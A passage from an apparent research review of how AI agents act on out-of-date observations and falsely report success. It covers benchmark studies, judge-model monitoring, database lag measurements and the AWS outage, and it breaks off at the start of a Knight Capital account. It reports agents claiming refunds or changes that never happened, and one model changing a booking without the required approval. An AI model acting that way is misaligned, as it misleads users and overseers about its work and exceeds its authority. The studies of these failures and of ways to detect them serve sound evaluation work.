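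*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* uses a small model to monitor the screen continuously and answer fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the agent's target is still there. The harness can then interrupt the main model's reasoning or discard its action before it executes. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, this raised success from 39.5% to 44.2% with a large model and made no difference with a small one. The gain is about two tasks, so it may be partly due to chance. On 100 desktop tasks, success stayed about the same, but the agent spent 33% less time on everything other than reasoning.

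A harness can also avoid taking an observation too early. *WEBSERV* (2025), a training environment for web agents, waits after each action until the page has had no outstanding network requests for a set period, such as half a second. If the page doesn't reach that state, it returns an error, so the agent knows the page did not settle.

### Ordinary drift and deliberate exploitation

Ordinary changes happen independently of what the agent is doing, so the risk of one occurring between the look and the act is roughly proportional to the length of that gap. Shortening the gap from ten seconds to 0.13 should remove nearly all the errors, and many of the remaining changes would not affect the agent's target. An attacker who controls the page can choose both the change and its timing, which makes a harmful change during the gap much more likely. Jiang and colleagues' constructed test cases are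 closer to an attack, since every change affected the agent's target. Their tests on real sites produced the same errors without an attacker, but they chose sites that change constantly. None of these studies measured how often agents make such errors on ordinary websites.

Checks that work against drift may fail against an attacker. Ordinary changes that matter usually show on the screen, where comparing screenshots can find them. Xu's check stopped the action in all 180 hostile trials with a visible change, but in almost none of the 45 where the screen looked the same. Xu therefore recommends checking the page's underlying structure as well. A hostile page can also keep changing so that the check stops every attempt to act, which prevents the agent from finishing its task but is much less harmful than a wrong purchase.

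Little research has addressed this problem so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and places only two in the check-to-use category, one of them on browser agents. The review also describes a flaw in earlier versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. The flaw, which Anthropic has since fixed, did not require the project to change, because the code could run before the check was complete.

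## False success in recorded agent runs

A page that changes at a bad moment can mislead even an agent that checks its work, but most of the false reports found in recorded runs occurred because the agent either didn't look at its environment or didn't act on what it saw. When researchers compare the logs with the final state of the test's database or simulated room, they often find that work the agent reported as finished is missing or wrong. In nearly all of these tests, the agent could have discovered the problem by reading the environment, which would have given a correct and current answer.

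### Refunds that don't exist

Advani looked for false success in 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service test. A language model plays the customer, the agent replies and uses tools, and a program compares the final database with the one the task requires. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In one example, an agent tells an airline customer that it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database has no record of a refund.

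Advani labeled the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. Completion phrases include "successfully" and "has been", and failure phrases include "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A failed run with a completion phrase and no failure phrase counts as a false success, and one with only a failure phrase counts as an honest failure. Runs with both or neither are ambiguous.

| Kind of task | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False success, share of all runs |
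|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

About one in ten airline or retail runs ended with a false claim of success. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with the phrase search 91.5% of the time, and most disagreements involved messages that mixed a claim with a hedge. The labels are therefore a good guide to how agents ended their conversations.

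The false-success labels are a weaker guide to whether the particular action an agent claimed was missing, because the search looks only at the last message and the test grades the whole task. Suppose a customer wants a flight changed and a bag added, and the agent changes the flight, forgets the bag and writes that the flight "has been changed". The run counts as a false success even though the sentence is true. That label is defensible, since the customer may think the bag was added too, but some of the 616 false successes are probably incomplete reports rather than invented ones.

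The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in this reasoning, the model tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. Longer reasoning does not help an agent verify its work if it builds on the same unverified assumption.

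### Customers who can check for themselves

In the telecom tasks, the agent helps a simulated customer with a faulty device, and the customer can see whether the device works. An agent that wrongly announces a repair may immediately hear that the problem is still there. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can look at the records, so a false claim goes unchallenged. This would explain why the telecom figure is so low, and would mean that the customer's independent check prevents most false reports.

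The data fit this explanation but can't establish it. They include only one telecom domain, with just 15 false successes. That domain also differs from the others in its tasks, tools and policies, any of which could change how agents end a conversation. For example, when an agent can't repair a phone, the obvious next step may be to pass the customer to a person, which the phrase search counts as an honest failure.

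Unrecognised wording can't fully explain the gap between the telecom and airline runs. The search may miss some false claims about repairs and count those runs as ambiguous, but even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline figure. A proper test would run the same airline tasks twice and let the simulated customer look up the booking in only one version.

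### Agents that grade themselves

Advani also examined AppWorld, the suite of simulated personal apps. When an AppWorld agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, so its wording doesn't need to be interpreted. The runs came from much older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder.

Two of the four agent designs filled in the status field 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". Advani excluded them because their reports carry no information about how the task went. In the other two designs, 1,879 failed runs included a status, and the agent reported success in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

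That figure looks far worse than the 45% and 47% from customer service, but the figures cover different sets of runs. The AppWorld figure excludes 1,042 runs of the same two designs that stopped without writing a status. Counting them all as failures would lower the share of false success to 49%. Leaving out the ambiguous runs in tau2-bench would raise the airline share to 54% and the retail share to 63%.

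A user might care more about how often a report of success is true. Agents in the two AppWorld designs reported success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false. All 454 of their reports of failure were correct.

Among failed runs with a status, 88% of those on the easiest tasks reported success, compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success made 23 calls on average, while those that reported failure made 37. These false reports seem to come from stopping early rather than from working hard and misreading the result. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely reported success made more calls than those that reported failure, averaging 51 compared with 34.

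### Failed runs that look finished

Current models make the same kind of mistake in longer business tasks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent checks the reservation and tells the traveller it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

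ThinkingBox is a test environment for such tasks. Its benchmark has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's IT and HR support. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records, which the agent can change only through the tools it receives. A program then compares the final records with the expected ones, regardless of the steps the agent took. Some tasks also include a check of the final message, for example whether the agent told the traveller that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

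In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 121,680 attempts by 12 models. Of those attempts, 79,853 failed, and they asked how many of the failures someone could have noticed from the log alone.

| What the log shows | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a finished message and no question | 85% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 81% |
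| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67% |

Two-thirds of the failures, or 53,697 attempts, thus had every outward sign of success. Only 41,827 attempts succeeded, so at least 56% of the attempts that looked successful had failed. This share depends on which models were in the sample, and several were weak. The strongest model in the paper, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its attempts, while MiniMax-M2.5 passed 0.2%.

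Nobody compared what the agents wrote with what they had done, so the 67% is not a rate of false claims. In one of the recorded failures, an insurance customer asks for more time to pay. The agent reads that the customer has already had the maximum of two extensions in 12 months, but it breaks the rule by granting a third, which it reports accurately.

The agent entered a wrong value in 78% of the recorded failures and made a change that the task didn't call for in 43%, but it left out a required change in only 25%. An attempt can fall into more than one of these groups. A duplicate would count as an unrequested change, but Li and colleagues don't separate duplicates from other extra changes. The comparison is also strict, so a single missing tag fails an attempt.

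### Accurate warnings that agents ignored

Li and colleagues gave each failure one main label. On average across 14 models, 80% were labeled "tool usage", meaning the agent met a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search and didn't recover. The share was higher for some of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5 (96%) and GPT-6 Astra (97%). Tool usage takes priority over the other labels, so these attempts may also have had other faults. The labels describe what the log contains and don't prove what caused the failure, but the agent had received some sign of trouble in about four out of five failures.

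In one case, a bank employee with read-only access to an administration tool asks for permission to edit. The agent looks up the employee's access, confirms this, and requests the higher level. The request returns an error because the employee already has access to that application. The agent ignores the error and tells the employee that it has updated the access. It should have revoked the old access, granted the new one and recorded the change in a support ticket.

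The error message was accurate but not very helpful, because it didn't include the access level. The agent had read that level one step earlier and could have read it again. Neither a fresher database nor an idempotency key would have changed the outcome.

In another attempt, the agent got an empty list like the ones in the four-charge run. It had searched for a customer's support tickets by email address, but the system files tickets under a user number. The agent searched again with the number and found the ticket. In a live system, an agent that gets an empty list has to consider three explanations: the record doesn't exist, the list is out of date, or the query is wrong. Waiting helps only if the list is out of date.

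Training results are further evidence that these failures came largely from the agents' behaviour. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveller who wants to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that requires a manager's approval. The open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. Microsoft then trained the model on other tasks, rewarding it only when the final records were right. Afterwards, it left the booking alone in all 20 attempts, and its pass rate on the whole benchmark rose from 52% to 61%. The tools and their responses had not changed, so the untrained model had failed to use information it was already getting.

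### Judging completion by eye

An agent that controls a body in a simulated house usually has to judge from what it sees whether an action worked. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test of this ability. The agent receives one camera image per step and no message about whether its actions succeeded. It must end each task with a report, such as "success" or "the lamp is on", which a program compares with the hidden state of the house.

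VIGIL scores agents on W, the share of tasks where the house ended in the required state, and B, the share where the agent also reported this correctly. Models with similar W scores could have very different B scores. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had a W of 40.4% and a B of 37.1%, while InternVL3.5-38B had 39.9% and 17.4%.

InternVL scored low mainly because it often made no report. In 201 of the 399 tasks where it had reached the goal, it kept moving around until it ran out of steps. This is the reverse of false success, but it could be just as harmful with a payment service, since an agent that doesn't recognise finished work may do it again.

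Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely reported success in 70% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 in 54%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had neither moved closer to the object nor changed anything relevant. The logs don't show whether these agents misjudged the scene or used the report to end a task they couldn't do.

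In the simplest tasks, the agent only has to look at a visible object and report its state. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74% on W but only 46% on B in these tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored 93% and 72%. Some of the errors may be mistakes of vision, but none can come from an out-of-date image, because the object doesn't change.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents two extra signals after each action, one for being too far from an object and one for a blocked path. Better feedback on single actions did not always lead to better final reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 14 points on W and 13 on B, so it correctly reported nearly all of its extra successes. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its B rose by less than a point.

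### Asking another model to read the transcript

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model judge from the transcript whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on a balanced sample of tau2-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

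The highest score from any judge with any prompt was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.58. Checklists and step-by-step instructions didn't help much, and neither did giving the judge the full task specification, which the agent never had.

The agent's closing message seems to cause much of the problem. When the judges compared false successes with honest failures, their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge unaffected by wording should have scored about 0.5, the chance level. The judges instead rated the confident failures as more complete than the candid ones. All the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

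Simple statistical classifiers did better. Advani trained them on the words and word pairs in the transcripts, and they scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks they had not seen in training. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than a linear model. The labels came from phrases in the last message, which the classifiers could have learned to recognise, so Advani retrained one without that message. On a random split of the runs it scored 0.92, compared with 0.93 for one that used only the last message. Signs of failure therefore appear throughout the conversation. They don't carry over well to other kinds of work, since classifiers trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70.

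On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and a classifier 0.95, but this comparison doesn't measure how well either can tell true reports of success from false ones, which is what a company needs to know. The sample contained only failed runs, some falsely reported as successes and some honestly reported as failures. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, so the correct answer was always no, and a perfect judge would have scored 0.5. The classifier learned to predict which agents would report success, which a harness can read directly from the status field.

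Advani also estimated how useful each method would be if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier would catch 72% of the false successes, and half of its warnings would be correct. The best judge would catch 13%, with 58% of its warnings correct. These figures come from different mixes of runs, as a short calculation shows:

share of false successes in the sample = (correct warnings × runs reviewed) / false successes caught

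For the classifier this gives 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72 = 7%, and for the judge 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13 = 45%. In a sample where 7% of the runs are false successes, the judge would catch about 15% of them, and only about one warning in nine would be correct. The classifier does perform better, and the judge's 58% greatly overstates how well the judge performs.

Neither method checks whether the refund exists. If somebody deletes the refund a minute later, the transcript and any score based on it stay the same. A query to the payment records shows whether the refund is there, provided the records are current. The test programs can compare the records with the correct final state because the author of each task has written that state down. A company has no such answer key for a new request, but its harness can still look up the refund or booking that the agent mentions. For a claim that names a record,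 this lookup is more reliable and uses less compute than asking a model to judge from the transcript whether the task is finished.

### How much of this evidence concerns staleness

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closest to having a category for out-of-date observations. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, and sorted the failures into seven types: environment errors, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgotten constraints, accumulated earlier errors and memory limits. Environment errors include outside disturbances and an agent's failure to notice that something has or hasn't changed.

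The examples given of environment errors include several different kinds of failure. A database agent keeps querying columns by their old names after somebody has renamed them, which is a stale observation in the strict sense. An operating-system agent gets a "permission denied" error and carries on as if the command had worked, although the feedback was accurate and immediate. A web agent concludes that it has reached one person's profile while the screen still shows another's. A robot drops a block and doesn't look again. Only the database agent relied on an observation that had once been true, and it could have read the current column names at any time. A count of environment errors would therefore greatly overstate the role of staleness.

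Wang and colleagues found that planning errors and lost constraints grew more important as tasks became longer. They used a language model to assign the failure types, and its labels agreed strongly with a person's on 40 failed runs (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two people who independently labelled 40 runs agreed less, at 0.61, so the types leave room for interpretation. The model's strong agreement with the person doesn't contradict Advani's results on judges, because the model only had to explain runs that were already known to have failed.

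Advani's 616 tau2-bench runs and 1,425 AppWorld runs, plus the 53,697 ThinkingBox failures that looked finished, total about 55,700 runs. In all three environments, the agent queries a simulated database that shows each change immediately, and ThinkingBox also keeps other programs away from the agent's records. Visibility lag can therefore explain practically none of these failures. Some agents may have relied on an old reading that their own later actions had made out of date, but a second query would have returned the current data.

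LIMBO is different because its agents faced late commits and repeated deliveries that no query could reveal in time. They reported completion in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. The figures from the two kinds of test shouldn't be added or averaged. A harness that queries the records before accepting an agent's final report would catch many of the false claims in tau2-bench, but it would miss a LinkedIn post still waiting in a queue.

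The near-zero share for lag comes from how researchers build these tests. They need the same actions to produce the same result every time, so they remove delays and outside changes. Logs from such tests can't show how often lag misleads agents that work with live services.

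## Measured lag and stale reads in deployed systems

LIMBO includes lag, but Li had to assume its size. Read-backs are up to two or three minutes behind, and late requests take effect between 40 seconds and two hours after the agent sends them. Measurements of real services offer a check on these values, although most are about a decade old or older and none involved a language model.

### Half a second on SimpleDB

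In *Data Consistency Properties and the Trade-offs in Commercial Cloud Storages*, Wada, Fekete and colleagues (2011) tested several cloud services as an ordinary customer would. On SimpleDB, an Amazon database, their program wrote the current time into a record every few seconds and read the record about 40 times a second. They ran it for five minutes every hour over 11 days in October 2010.

SimpleDB offered "consistent" reads, which always returned the latest value, and "eventually consistent" reads, which returned it only 33% of the time in the first 450 milliseconds after a write. That share then rose steeply, passing 99% 516 milliseconds after the write in a typical run. Wada and colleagues suspect that SimpleDB kept three copies, updated one immediately and the others about half a second later, and sent each eventually consistent read to a random copy.

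Reading again soon afterwards therefore helped little. In 23% of successive pairs of reads during those 450 milliseconds, the program saw the new value and then the old one. If each read has a one-in-three chance of being current, five quick reads all return the old value with probability (2/3)⁵, or 13%. A single read one second after the write was almost always current, but 21 of the 258 runs had a stale read more than a second after a write, and two had one after more than four seconds.

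Developers had little reason to accept the stale reads, because consistent reads cost the same and were no slower. The other services rarely returned old data. Microsoft's Azure storage never did, and Google's App Engine database did so in 11 of 3.3 million eventually consistent reads when one application wrote the data and another read it.

Wada and colleagues also saw no stale data on S3, Amazon's file storage service, which then promised only eventual consistency for overwritten files. Bermbach and Tai (2011), in *Eventual consistency*, tested S3 under a heavy load of simultaneous writes and found stale reads. A service that returns current data in a light test can still return stale data when it is busy.

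### Predicting the lag from message delays

*Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis et al., 2012) calculates how stale reads arise in databases that keep several copies of the data. Suppose a write goes to three copies and counts as complete when one confirms it, and a read uses whichever copy answers first. The read is stale if it reaches that copy before the write does. The chance of this depends on how much message delays vary, so a few very slow writes can cause more stale reads than a slightly higher average delay.

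They simulated this race many times, using response times supplied by the social networks LinkedIn and Yammer. Results from a test on Cassandra, a real database, closely matched the model's predictions. The table shows how long a reader must wait after a completed write for a 99.9% chance of getting current data. In the last column, each read consults two of the three copies.

| Source of the response times | Current immediately after the write | Wait, one copy read | Wait, two copies read |
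|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state disks | 97.4% | 1.85 ms | None |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 ms | 13.6 ms |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 ms | 202 ms |
| Copies on several continents | 33% | 113 ms | 30.2 ms |

Right after a write, Yammer's reads return current data more often than reads from LinkedIn's spinning disks, but Yammer takes 30 times longer to reach 99.9% current reads because about one write in a hundred was very slow. The last row adds an assumed 75 milliseconds to each message between continents.

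These are estimates of what would happen under weak settings, not records of stale reads that users received. Yammer read two copies and waited for two confirmations of each write, which rules out stale reads in this model. Bailis and colleagues also left out periods of machine failure, when lag is likely to be longest.

### Facebook measured from inside and outside

*Existential Consistency* (Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2015) measured stale reads at Facebook, which kept its posts, profiles and "likes" in databases in several regions, with layers of caches in front of them. The researchers logged every request to one in a million objects for 12 days in August 2015, about 2.7 billion requests in total. A program then searched the logs for read results that a linearizable system could not have returned.

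"Existential Consistency: Measuring and Understanding Consistency at Facebook" reports 3,628 consistency errors among 937 million reads of items such as posts and profiles, a rate of 0.0004%. The rate for links between items, such as likes, was 0.0007%. These are lower bounds, because the analysis allowed for clock differences between machines and counted only certain errors. Without the clock allowance, the rate for items rises to 0.00066%.

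The rates are low mainly because people read Facebook far more often than they change it. Only one request in about 450 for these items was a write, so most reads came long after the last change. An agent that checks its own action reads just after a write, when a stale result is most likely. The same log contains about one stale read for every 620 writes. That ratio covers all readers, and Facebook's design normally lets people see their own changes, so neither the ratio nor the low rates measure the risk that an agent's read-back will be stale.

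Lag also rises sharply during failures. Lu and colleagues describe an event that delayed the messages that make Facebook's caches discard old data. About 10% of requests for photo comments could then return different results depending on which cache the user reached.

Freitas, Leitão and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing the Consistency of Online Services*, worked from outside, through the programming interfaces that an agent would use. Programs in Oregon, Tokyo and Ireland posted messages and repeatedly listed the recent posts. In 8,183 tests, the results varied enormously between services:

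| Service | Tests in which a program missed its own post | Tests in which a post appeared and then vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook news feed | 99% | 46% |
| Google+ | 22% | 25% |
| Facebook groups | 0% | One test |
| Blogger | 0% | 0% |

The 99% and the 0.0004% can both be right. Freitas and colleagues counted a test as a failure if any reading missed the post, and they began reading immediately after posting. Facebook's news feed also selects posts by how likely they are to interest the reader, so a post could be missing even if every copy of the data was current. Most programs missed their own post only once or twice per test, and readings were 300 milliseconds apart, so where lag was the cause, it probably lasted under a second.

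On Google+, programs in different places often took seconds to see the same posts, and some took more than ten seconds to see them in the same order. In Facebook groups, posts that one program made within the same second always appeared in reverse order, apparently because of how the service broke ties. An agent that made several posts within a second and assumed the top one was its latest would edit the wrong post, however long it waited.

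Neither outside measurement can be repeated, because Google+ and Facebook have since withdrawn the functions that Freitas and colleagues used. Facebook later built FlightTracker, which uses "Tickets" to track recent writes. *Consistency across Read-Optimized Online Stores at Facebook* (Shi, Pruett and colleagues) describes eventual consistency as the baseline, but users are guaranteed to see their own writes and applications can request the latest data.

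### What providers document now

In December 2020, Amazon made S3 strongly consistent for all customers. Its announcement, quoted in *S3 Strong Consistency* (2020), promised no extra cost and no change in performance. AWS now states that after a successful write, any later read returns the latest version and any later listing includes the change. An agent that saves a report and then lists the folder can therefore expect to see the report. The early measurements of S3 no longer describe the service, though customers did not have to change their code. Wada and colleagues had warned that a provider could change a service for better or worse without notice.

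Other services still document reads that may lag, usually alongside a way to get a current one:

| Service | Reads that may lag | How to get a current reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Search, normally by less than a minute | Use list calls |
| Chargebee | Lists | Request the single record |
| Cosmos DB | Reads at its weaker settings | Choose strong consistency, if only one region accepts writes |
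| Aurora Global Database | Reads outside the main region, by default | Use the GLOBAL setting, which waits for the copy to catch up |
| Amazon Keyspaces | Reads from one copy | Read from a majority of the copies |

The last two rows come from AWS. Its example of an agent misled by lag assumes a delay of only two seconds. In every case, the developer has to know about the lag and ask for the more current reading.

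Support for idempotency keys is just as uneven. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours, Chargebee keeps them for 30 minutes, and some services don't accept them. The software that runs an agent can also repeat actions. AWS's tool for resuming interrupted programs reruns a step after any interruption unless the developer chooses the at-most-once setting.

### What a tool can declare under the Model Context Protocol

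Many agents reach such services through MCP, so what a tool can declare there limits what the agent can know about it. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists four optional yes-or-no hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches outside systems. Without hints, a client should assume the worst, including that repeating a call is harmful.

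Clients must also treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The post distinguishes a hint, which is useful even if some servers get it wrong, from a contract, which has to be true. Retry safety is closer to a contract, since wrongly marking a payment as safe to retry can lead to a customer being charged twice. None of the four hints covers how far a read-back lags, how long a request can stay pending or how to find out what happened to it.

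In March 2026, MarlzRana (2026) proposed adding an idempotency key to tool calls in one of the protocol's software kits. A contributor replied that the kit could not include a field that was not in the specification, and that the protocol's maintainers had deferred keys to a future proposal. The list of changes in the July 2026 specification does not include idempotency keys.

Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol let a client reconnect after a broken connection and collect the messages it had missed. Under the new rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a broken response stream loses the request, and the client must issue it again with a new identifier. The server may already have acted on the first request, for example by charging a card. The rule probably describes how to retry and doesn't require clients to retry every harmful action, but a client that follows it automatically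 will duplicate any action the server had already completed. Because the identifier changes, the server can't use it to recognise the repeat.

A server can still add its own protection by issuing a label, called a handle, that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an example server that keeps records of past calls for this purpose, but the records expire with their handles.

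The specification has an extension called Tasks for long jobs. The server immediately returns a handle, which the client uses to check the job's status until the job ends. These checks are short and safe to repeat, so the client avoids one long wait that could time out. However, TinyFish, writing about an earlier version of Tasks, notes that a client that loses the first response has no safe way to retry, because it never learned the handle. The July version still has the server issue the handle, and it removes the function that listed existing tasks.

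The July version also requires a freshness value on some results, such as lists of tools and the contents of resources. This value indicates how long a client may reuse a result, not how far behind the data was when the server sent it. The requirement does not cover the results of ordinary tool calls, which agents mostly rely on to check their work.

### Controllers that act on old copies

Short lags can do serious damage in programs that act quickly. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, depends on programs called controllers. A controller compares the requested state with the state it observes, then acts to make them match, for example by starting a missing copy of a program. It runs much the same loop as an agent, but without a language model. It usually reads from an in-memory copy of the system's records, which can be out of date.

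Sun, Luo and colleagues built a tool called Sieve to test how controllers cope, and described it in *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (2022). Sieve first runs a controller normally and records how the system changes. It then repeats the run with one of three disturbances:

- It crashes the controller partway through a series of changes.
- It connects the controller to a server that has fallen behind, so the controller sees the past again.
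- It makes the controller miss a state that lasted only briefly.

Sieve flags any difference in the system's final state as a possible bug. It found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, and developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22 when the paper appeared. The consequences included lost data, security holes and resources that nobody cleaned up. For example, a controller that rereads an old state can act on a past request to delete a database and delete a newer one with the same name.

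The 46 bugs don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because Sieve causes the disturbances itself. But the controllers were ordinary programs that engineers had written and tested, so language models are not the only systems that act on old state.

Kubernetes has several defences against stale reads. A deletion request can include the unique identifier of the intended object, and the server refuses the request if a newer object has taken its place. The controller that keeps a set number of program copies running keeps count of those it has just started, and starts no more until they appear in its own records or five minutes have passed. This prevents it from repeating an action merely because its records are out of date. Since version 1.31, released in 2024, the central server can answer from its cache without returning old data by first checking the latest version number and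 waiting until the cache has reached it. That check does not refresh the copy in a controller's memory.

### Are delays of minutes realistic?

LIMBO's two-minute lag is more than 200 times as long as the usual lag on SimpleDB. In normal conditions, the measured databases caught up within milliseconds or about a second, and even Google+ usually needed only seconds. A model that takes several seconds to choose its next step would rarely get a stale read from such a lag. In the four-charge run, the agent first checked about 35 seconds after the charge, so with any of these ordinary lags the customer would have been charged only once. A harness that checks a few milliseconds after an error is much more likely to read stale data.

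LIMBO's slow readings, however, come from a search function, a sent-mail folder and a social media feed, not from the main database. Stripe documents a search lag of up to a minute under normal conditions. None of the studies above measured a search index, so two minutes is a reasonable guess for a slow index but probably not for a typical one.

Average lag may also be the wrong comparison, because agents most need read-backs after timeouts and errors. These are more common when a service is in trouble, which is also when its copies fall furthest behind. Facebook's delayed messages and Stripe's warning about outages fit this pattern. The five-minute limit in Kubernetes suggests its engineers wanted to allow for delays longer than LIMBO's. LIMBO's lags are therefore best understood as conditions during a fault. The 13.4% duplicate rate with lagging reads would probably be much lower if the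 lag were one second.

The evidence on late commits is weaker, because these studies all timed how long a completed write took to become visible, and none followed a request that a client had given up on. The slowest write Yammer reported took about 4.5 seconds, far less than LIMBO's 40-second minimum, but Yammer's figures are for database writes, not requests waiting in a queue at a payment company or social network.

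Long delays are more plausible for work that is inherently slow. If a software release takes 20 minutes and the client stops waiting after 30 seconds, the release is a late commit even though nothing has gone wrong. For charges and posts, nobody has published how often a request that timed out takes effect more than a minute later, which is the figure that matters most for an agent's decision to retry.

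## Incidents in which automated systems acted on out-of-date state

Incident reports show some of what programs do with out-of-date readings, which measurements of service lag don't cover. The reports include only failures that somebody wrote up. Of the four main cases below, two involve ordinary software and two involve agents built on language models, one running a simulated business and the other working on a real person's computer.

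### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates service names into network addresses.

Two kinds of program share this work. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should handle requests to each endpoint (an address that customers connect to). Three Enactors, running independently in separate locations, pick up the latest plan and apply it to the endpoints one by one. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. AWS describes what happened next:

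| Stage | What was true | What the program relied on | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The first Enactor had a newer plan than the one in use | Its one-time check, which confirmed this | Began updating endpoints, with unusually long delays |
| Delay | The Planner had written many newer plans, and a second Enactor was applying the newest | The first Enactor's original check | Kept retrying its own plan |
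| Overwrite | The main endpoint used the newest plan | The same check, now out of date | Replaced the newest plan with a much older one |
| Clean-up | The main endpoint used the old plan | The second Enactor's rule for deleting very old plans | Deleted the old plan and, with it, every address for the main endpoint |
| 11:48 PM | The main endpoint had no addresses | Records left in an inconsistent state | No Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand |

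The first Enactor's reading was accurate when it made the check, so a linearizable read would have returned the same result. The plan in use changed after the check but before the Enactor acted, and in this case no attacker or language model was involved.

A conditional write would have closed the gap between checking a plan's age and applying the plan. Suppose the first Enactor holds plan 100 and finds plan 99 in use, but plan 140 is in use by the time it reaches the main endpoint. If its update applies only if the plan in use is older than plan 100, the update fails. The Enactors already used transactions to keep two of them working at once from leaving an endpoint with a mixture of plans. But those transactions evidently did not compare the plans' ages, or the old plan would not have been applied. Checking again before each endpoint would have made the gap much shorter but not closed it.

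The clean-up had a similar flaw. It chose plans to delete by age, which is normally safe because an old plan is no longer in use. A lookup of the main endpoint just before the deletion would probably have found the old plan there, and a lookup afterward would have returned nothing. AWS's engineers identified the DNS records as the source at 12:38 AM, 50 minutes into the outage.

The lag in this incident resulted from the outage and did not cause it. Customers who keep copies of their DynamoDB tables in several regions could still use the copies outside Northern Virginia. But changes travelled slowly to and from Northern Virginia, and the copies there did not fully catch up until 2:32 AM. Some changes may therefore have taken more than two and a half hours to arrive, far longer than LIMBO's two or three minutes. After engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 AM, some customers still could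 not connect for up to 15 minutes because their computers were using stored copies of the old DNS answer.

### Other automatic systems in the same outage

The outage lasted into the next afternoon, partly because the first failure caused problems in other programs. The system that starts new virtual machines must hold a lease on each physical server, which gives it the right to manage that server for a limited time. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unavailable. When it came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out, and it then queued more. An agent can get stuck in a similar loop if its login codes always expire before it can enter them. Engineers broke the loop by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines, which emptied the queues.

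Later, a program that checks the health of load balancers (machines that distribute incoming requests) began testing new machines before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines failed the test, so the program took them out of service, then put them back when the next test succeeded. The machines were in fact unreachable when tested, but the program treated these early results as evidence of a fault, as an agent does when it reads a screen that has not finished loading. Engineers turned off part of this automation at 9:36 AM.

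AWS designed its support website to bypass the system that supplies account information if that system did not respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the website used them and locked out legitimate customers.

### Knight Capital's missing count

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the exchanges had supplied 400 and then 600, the router had to stop sending orders. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

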